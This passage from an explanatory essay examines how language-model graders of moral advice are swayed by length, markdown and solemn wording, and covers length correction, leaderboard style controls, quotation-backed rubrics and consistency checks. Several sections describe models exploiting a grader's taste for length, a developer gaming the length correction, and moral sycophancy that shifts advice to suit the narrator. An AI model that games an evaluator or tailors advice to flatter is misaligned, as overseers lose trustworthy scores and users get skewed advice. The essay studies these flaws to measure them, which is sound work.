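Markdown might simply be easier to read. To check, two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o was close to that figure, but the other four graders chose markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. With so few pairs, the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, but the largest could not. (A third volunteer picked the first answer every time. Soumik had randomised the order, so those choices split almost evenly between markdown and prose, and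 the analysis left them out.)

These readers chose the answer they would rather read and use. A moral test must also ask them whether the reasoning is the same.

The preference for markdown also depended on the topic. Claude chose markdown every time on factual questions but showed no overall preference in creative writing. A grader's results on general chat may therefore be weak evidence of how it grades moral advice.

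### An invented result, worked through

Suppose that 100 dilemmas remain after the readers' check and the grader scores every version from 0 to 100. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Version | Average score | Change from the plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer that reasons well | 71 | |
| Same answer with solemn phrases | 74 | +3 (±2) |
| Same answer with neutral filler | 73 | +2 (±2) |
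| Ethical-sounding answer that weighs nothing | 59 | -12 (±2) |

The margins are based on an assumed standard deviation of 10 points in the changes across dilemmas. With 100 dilemmas, the standard error is 10/√100 = 1 point, so the 95% margin is about 2 points.

The solemn phrases raised the score by 3 points, but neutral filler of the same length raised it by 2. The 1-point difference is within the margin of error, so the test hasn't shown that moral wording raises the score by more than its length does. Without the filler comparison, a developer might have attributed the whole increase to the solemn tone.

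The controls help show how much a 3-point gain from solemn phrases matters. The grader scores good reasoning 12 points above empty prose, so if the phrases raised an empty answer's score by the same 3 points, they would close a quarter of the gap. A gain of that size could easily change which of two answers of similar quality scores higher.

Now suppose that the grader also compares the solemn copy with the plain answer. The copy wins in both orders for 38 dilemmas and the plain answer for 14. The other 48 are ties or presentation flips. The net preference is 0.38 - 0.14 = 0.24, and its margin of error is:

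1.96 × √((0.38 + 0.14 - 0.24²) ÷ 100) = 0.13

The true preference is therefore probably between 0.11 and 0.37. As with the added apologies in safety grading, this shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one. Pointwise scores measure the size of the effect better.

A developer who tests several cues should also correct for multiple testing. If ten cues have no effect and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

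### Removing length by regression

Matched pairs require new answers. For existing answers, a developer can estimate the effect of length statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. In AlpacaEval, a grader based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The researchers fitted this formula to its verdicts:

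chance of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50% and a sum of 1 gives 73%. The model term represents how well the model does against the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when that difference is large. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

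Verbosity raised the win rate much less after the correction. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers had been 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted for detail. With the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Dubois and colleagues also tried dividing the win rate by a function of length, a gentler version of the division in MoReBench-Hard. This improved on the raw win rate, but less than regression did.

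Another invented example shows what the regression removes. A model answers 200 dilemmas, and a grader compares its answers with a baseline's:

| Length of the model's answer | Dilemmas | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the baseline's | 100 | 50 |
| Much longer | 100 | 73 |

The raw win rate is 61.5%. Without the instruction term, the regression attributes the 23 extra wins to length and predicts a 50% win rate at equal length. This correction is right if the extra length is only padding.

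But suppose the model wrote more on difficult dilemmas and used the extra space to weigh considerations that the baseline only listed. It would then have earned the 23 wins, and the correction would still remove them. The lengths and verdicts would be the same if the extra text were padding, so the data can't show whether it was padding or reasoning.

One remedy would be to have experts judge a sample of the same pairs and fit the formula to their verdicts as well. If careful experts also favoured the longer answers, only the difference between the grader's length term and the experts' would count as bias.

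A developer can also game the correction by cutting short the answers on which a model does badly, because the formula then attributes the losses to their length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, they won only 3.7% of comparisons, but the correction raised that win rate to 25.9%. Restricting the size of the length term reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

### What leaderboards control for

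Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models with a regression on human votes. In August 2024 it added terms to the regression for length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang report in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini then fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered much more than formatting. They warn that longer answers may also be better, for example when the extra text explains the reasoning.

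Arena still published a style-controlled text ranking in 2026, as a user's complaint about a missing model shows (andreferretti, *Text style control is out of sync*). In May 2026 it also began counting votes from direct chats that it had turned into comparisons, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It added one term to correct for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left and another for the advantage of models from the same company as the earlier replies. Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard controls for length, markdown and loading time, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* from September 2025.

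None of these lists includes moral vocabulary, disclaimers or hedges. Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusal as a possible style feature, so a moral leaderboard could add regression terms for such cues. But moral words are harder to treat as pure style than headings. An answer that weighs the risk to patients will probably use "risk" and "patients" more often than one that doesn't, and the regression could penalize it for using those words.

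### Which instructions helped which grader

Another approach is to change how the grader works. Soumik tested nine strategies and gives detailed results for four: judging each pair in both orders and calling it a tie if the verdict changes, scoring five criteria before giving a verdict, reasoning step by step, and combining all three. The table compares two of these four against a minimal prompt. The chat columns show agreement with human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. The LLMBar columns show accuracy on about 200 pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

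| Grader | Chat, minimal | Chat, step by step | Chat, combined | LLMBar, minimal | LLMBar, step by step | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
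| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Testing four strategies on five graders gives 20 comparisons with the minimal prompt on the chat data. In a paired test, only two gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing: the combined strategy with Claude and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper also reports three significant gains, because a separate regression analysis adds step-by-step reasoning with Claude. Having the grader score criteria first, by itself, changed agreement on the chat data by only -1 to +2 points.

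Some of the gains may come from the graders declaring more ties. People called 24% of the chat comparisons ties, while Llama and Flash did so for about 4% with the minimal prompt. The combined strategy raised the graders' rate to 20% for Llama and 16% for Flash, closer to the human rate. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, any tie is a mistake, and the same strategy lowered Llama's accuracy by 13 points.

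LLMBar is the more relevant benchmark for a moral grader that must recognize when an ornate answer is empty, although it has no dedicated set of moral questions. Step-by-step reasoning performed best on LLMBar overall. It also reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it didn't reduce any grader's preference for length. Instructions can also fail in some cases but not others, as warnings about persuasion did in the mathematics tests. A developer should therefore rerun the matched test after every change to the prompt.

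### Tying each score to a quotation

A grader can also be required to show its evidence. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, developed a procedure called RULERS with three stages:

1. A model converts a human rubric into a checklist, which stays the same for every text. In the experiments it had 20 items.
2. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and supports each group of marks with short quotations. The system checks that each quotation appears where the grader says it does.
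3. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored texts converts the marks to the human scale.

The tests covered essays, summaries and short texts generated from data, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models as graders. Agreement with human scores improved in most settings. For school essays graded by GPT-4o mini, it rose from 0.46 with a single overall score to 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Applying the third stage to the overall scores raised agreement to only 0.54, so rescaling explains part of the gain.

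The quotations themselves contributed little to this agreement. Removing them lowered it on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.05, but each drop was within the margin of error.

Quotations are useful mainly because people can check them. If a grader wrongly credited the ornate answer with weighing the patients' safety against Tom's job, it would have to quote something, probably the sentence that calls patients' wellbeing paramount. The quotation check would accept that sentence because it is in the answer, but a person would see that it doesn't mention Tom's job. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric grading, treats traceable scores and freedom from irrelevant cues as separate problems.

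Some moral criteria are hard to judge from short quotations. An answer may take a whole paragraph to weigh the considerations, and no quotation can prove that it avoided harmful advice. RULERS allows evidence from whole paragraphs and can flag a case for human review when the evidence isn't directly observable. A moral rubric would probably need both options.

### When people and graders share a taste

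Hong and colleagues measured success by agreement with human scores, as most developers do. But this can't reveal a bias that the human scorers share with the grader. People who mark essays are supposed to reward good language and organisation, so a grader can match their marks partly by rewarding style.

According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's developers originally didn't control for length because people had biases similar to the grader's on the data they analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the grader's preference for length far more than they could probably have exploited people's. The main evidence for the accuracy of the later length correction is that it raised the correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena's voters also favoured longer answers, so a high correlation doesn't prove that length no longer affects the scores.

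In Soumik's results, the combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points. It also slightly raised Claude's preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.73, which a developer who looked only at agreement would have missed.

A grader can do well on preference data and still be poor at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues tested their graders on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and on JudgeBench, whose labels mark objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

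Raw agreement also exaggerates how well a grader does. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of human verdicts on MT-Bench, but its kappa was only 0.51. Kappa's correction for chance explains only part of the difference, because 84.9% agreement on two equally common verdicts would still give a kappa of about 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the raw figure excludes.

A better human check would have experts judge which answer is better reasoned, rather than which they prefer. It should include many pairs where the plainer answer is better reasoned, so that a grader can't agree with the experts just by rewarding style.

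### Wrong values or wrong weights?

When a grader disagrees with people about a moral question, it may be responding to different moral dimensions, or responding to the same ones too strongly or weakly. *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, measures these two problems separately. It represents each judgement as a list of numbers, one per moral dimension. Orientation is how closely the direction of the grader's list matches that of the human list, and calibration is how closely the sizes of the numbers match.

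In this invented example, experts and two graders respond to three considerations in Ruth's case. The cosine measures direction, with 1 as a perfect match, and the error is the root mean square difference from the experts:

| | Risk to patients | Honesty | Loyalty to Tom | Cosine | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Grader A | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.6 |
| Grader B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.57 | 2.4 |

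The graders' errors are nearly equal, so a single measure of disagreement would make the graders look equally bad. But halving all of grader A's responses would make them match the experts' exactly, whereas no overall rescaling could correct grader B, which ranks loyalty first. The two measures aren't fully independent, since a grader that overrated only loyalty would do worse on both.

The paper applied this method to 40 graders rating hate speech. Good orientation and good calibration usually went together among human annotators but were less closely linked among the graders. A grader that responds to the right considerations may therefore still weight them badly.

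The same distinction could help diagnose a style bias, although the paper didn't test this. A developer could compare a grader's responses to plain and solemn versions of the same answer. If every response rose by the same proportion, rescaling might be enough to correct the bias. If the phrase "deep loyalty" raised only the response to loyalty, the wording would have changed the weight the grader gives loyalty relative to other values.

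### Checks that need no grader

Some checks test the advising model directly. The developer asks it for a definite choice, changes something that shouldn't matter, and has a program count how often the choice changes.

The simplest test is to reverse the order of the options. If a model chooses "report" only when that option comes first, its choice doesn't depend on the dilemma. But a model that is consistently wrong will also pass, and in the DeepMind experiment consistency rose while judgement didn't improve. Reversing the order of two answers shown to a grader has the same limitation, because a grader that always prefers the longer answer will pass.

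Repeating the same question is an even weaker check. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly stable verdicts across repeated runs, yet both had a clear bias towards one position. Soumik found almost no position bias in Flash, but used pairs of identical answers, where a tie is an easy choice. Reversing the order of the answers is therefore more informative when they are realistic and differ from each other.

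Another check is to retell the conflict from the other side. In one version, Ruth might write that she found her colleague Tom asleep. In the other, Tom would write that Ruth found him asleep. Both versions must contain the same facts and end with the same question, such as whether Ruth should report the incident. A model shows moral sycophancy if its answer is yes when Ruth asks but no when Tom does.

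Retelling can raise false alarms, because narrators know and emphasise different things, and some of those differences may justify different advice. It can also miss failures, because a model that always recommends reporting would pass. So would a model that gave both narrators the ornate answer, unless the test counts a lack of commitment as a failure.

The developer can catch a model that always gives the same advice by changing a fact that should matter. If a second nurse was watching the ward while Tom slept, the plain answer recommends a private talk instead of a report. A model that changes its advice here, but not when the order or narrator changes, is at least responding to a relevant fact. It could still give a poor reason for the right choice, so a person or another model has to read the argument.
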